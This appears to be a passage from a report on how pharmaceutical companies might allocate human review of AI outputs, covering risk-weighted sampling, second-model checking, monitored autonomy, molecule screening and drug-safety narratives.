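A company that does not yet know where its AI is unreliable could find out from the human checks. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) presents an algorithm that divides a fixed number of checks among many tasks and moves more of them to the tasks where results show the greatest need. In drug development, the company would also have to weight each task by the harm an error could do. Otherwise the checks might go to frequent spelling mistakes while a rare dosing error was missed.

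Using a second model as the checker saves more time. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student feedback, used two models from different companies to screen studies independently. People then reviewed the disagreements, deciding on 303 records and keeping 80 of them. The software kept another 802 without human input.

At this stage, the people did not check the records on which the models agreed, so they would have missed any mistakes that the models shared. Keeping a few irrelevant papers does little harm in a literature search. But if two models agreed that a liver failure was "not serious", perhaps nobody would look at the case again.

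Autonomy with monitoring gives AI the most freedom to act without human approval. Nolla Health plans to use it in the last stage of its Utah pilot, and the agents in OrchestRA already redesign molecules without waiting for approval. CIOMS accepts drug-safety processes without a person in or on the loop only if they have a documented justification and safeguards. Monitoring reveals harm to individuals late, so autonomy suits work that a company can undo.

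A company could move towards less review as its evidence improves, and it should decide beforehand what would make it turn back:

| Change | Evidence that would justify it | Reason to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| From reviewing every item to scaling review to risk | A slow check of a random sample from the items people would skip, large enough to show that dangerous errors are below the company's limit | A dangerous error in a skipped item |
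| From a person to a second model on low-risk items | A count of real and planted errors that both models miss, including cases where they agree | A new version of either model |
| From a second model to autonomy with monitoring | A comparison on the same items showing that the AI alone causes no more harm than the AI with a reviewer, and a trial showing that staff notice failures in time to undo them | A failure that staff noticed too late |

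How far a company can reduce human checking will often depend on how many items it can sample. To show that dangerous errors affect fewer than one item in 1,000, it would have to check about 3,000 items carefully and find no such errors. A large drug-safety department could do that in a few weeks, but a small biotechnology company that writes two applications a year could not, so it would have good reason to keep reading everything.

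### Molecules for a screen

Suppose a generator suggests 200 molecules for a screen, a laboratory test of many compounds against one target. Some will not bind to the target despite high predicted scores. The screen measures binding, so such an error wastes a synthesis and a few days. Even if a bad compound passes, it must still go through animal studies before a volunteer takes it.

The safety argument therefore supports only a little human review here. Someone with the right knowledge should approve the target once, including whether the drug should block or enhance it. Software can reject impossible structures. A person should approve anything that could be dangerous to make or that someone could misuse.

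The decision to have a chemist also read all 200 suggestions depends mainly on money. At five minutes each, reading them takes about 17 hours. If each molecule costs $2,000 to make and test (an invented figure), rejecting 20 that would have failed saves $40,000, far more than the chemist's time costs. But the chemist may also reject molecules that would have worked, and these mistakes will go unnoticed because the molecules will never be made. In the blinded test by Llompart and colleagues, chemists did not prefer real compounds to an agent's, which gives some reason to doubt their choices.

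The company can measure how much the chemist's judgment helps by making 20 randomly chosen rejected molecules along with the approved ones. If the two groups do about equally well over several screens, the chemist's time would be better spent elsewhere, and the generator can select the next batch by itself.

### A safety narrative

Suppose a language model drafts the case history from the nurse's email and names hydroxyzine instead of hydralazine as the cause of the reaction, the swap that the drug-name check misses. No later experiment will test the claim, and safety assessors may count the case against the wrong drug. Someone who noticed the mistake could correct it, but people have little reason to look for it.

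*Working Group XIV*, the CIOMS page for the group that wrote the pharmacovigilance report, says that the reporting system exists to capture the details experts need to judge whether a drug caused a reaction in a particular person. The group welcomes AI that frees specialists from repetitive work so they can make these judgments, but warns that automation aimed only at efficiency could remove what people add.

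This argument supports checking every case against its source before anyone relies on it, but not every word needs equal attention. The specialist should check the suspect drug, the dose, the reaction, when it began, how serious it was and what happened to the patient. The rest of the text could get a lighter check, with a closer look at a random sample. In the trial CIOMS describes, staff still spent about 31 minutes on each case, which would allow about three minutes for each of the ten most important facts.

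The specialist can also read the whole source, which is impossible with 18,870 pages of animal studies. The nurse's email might take two minutes to read. By reading it before opening the draft, the specialist would form their own idea of which drug the nurse blamed and could notice anything the model left out.
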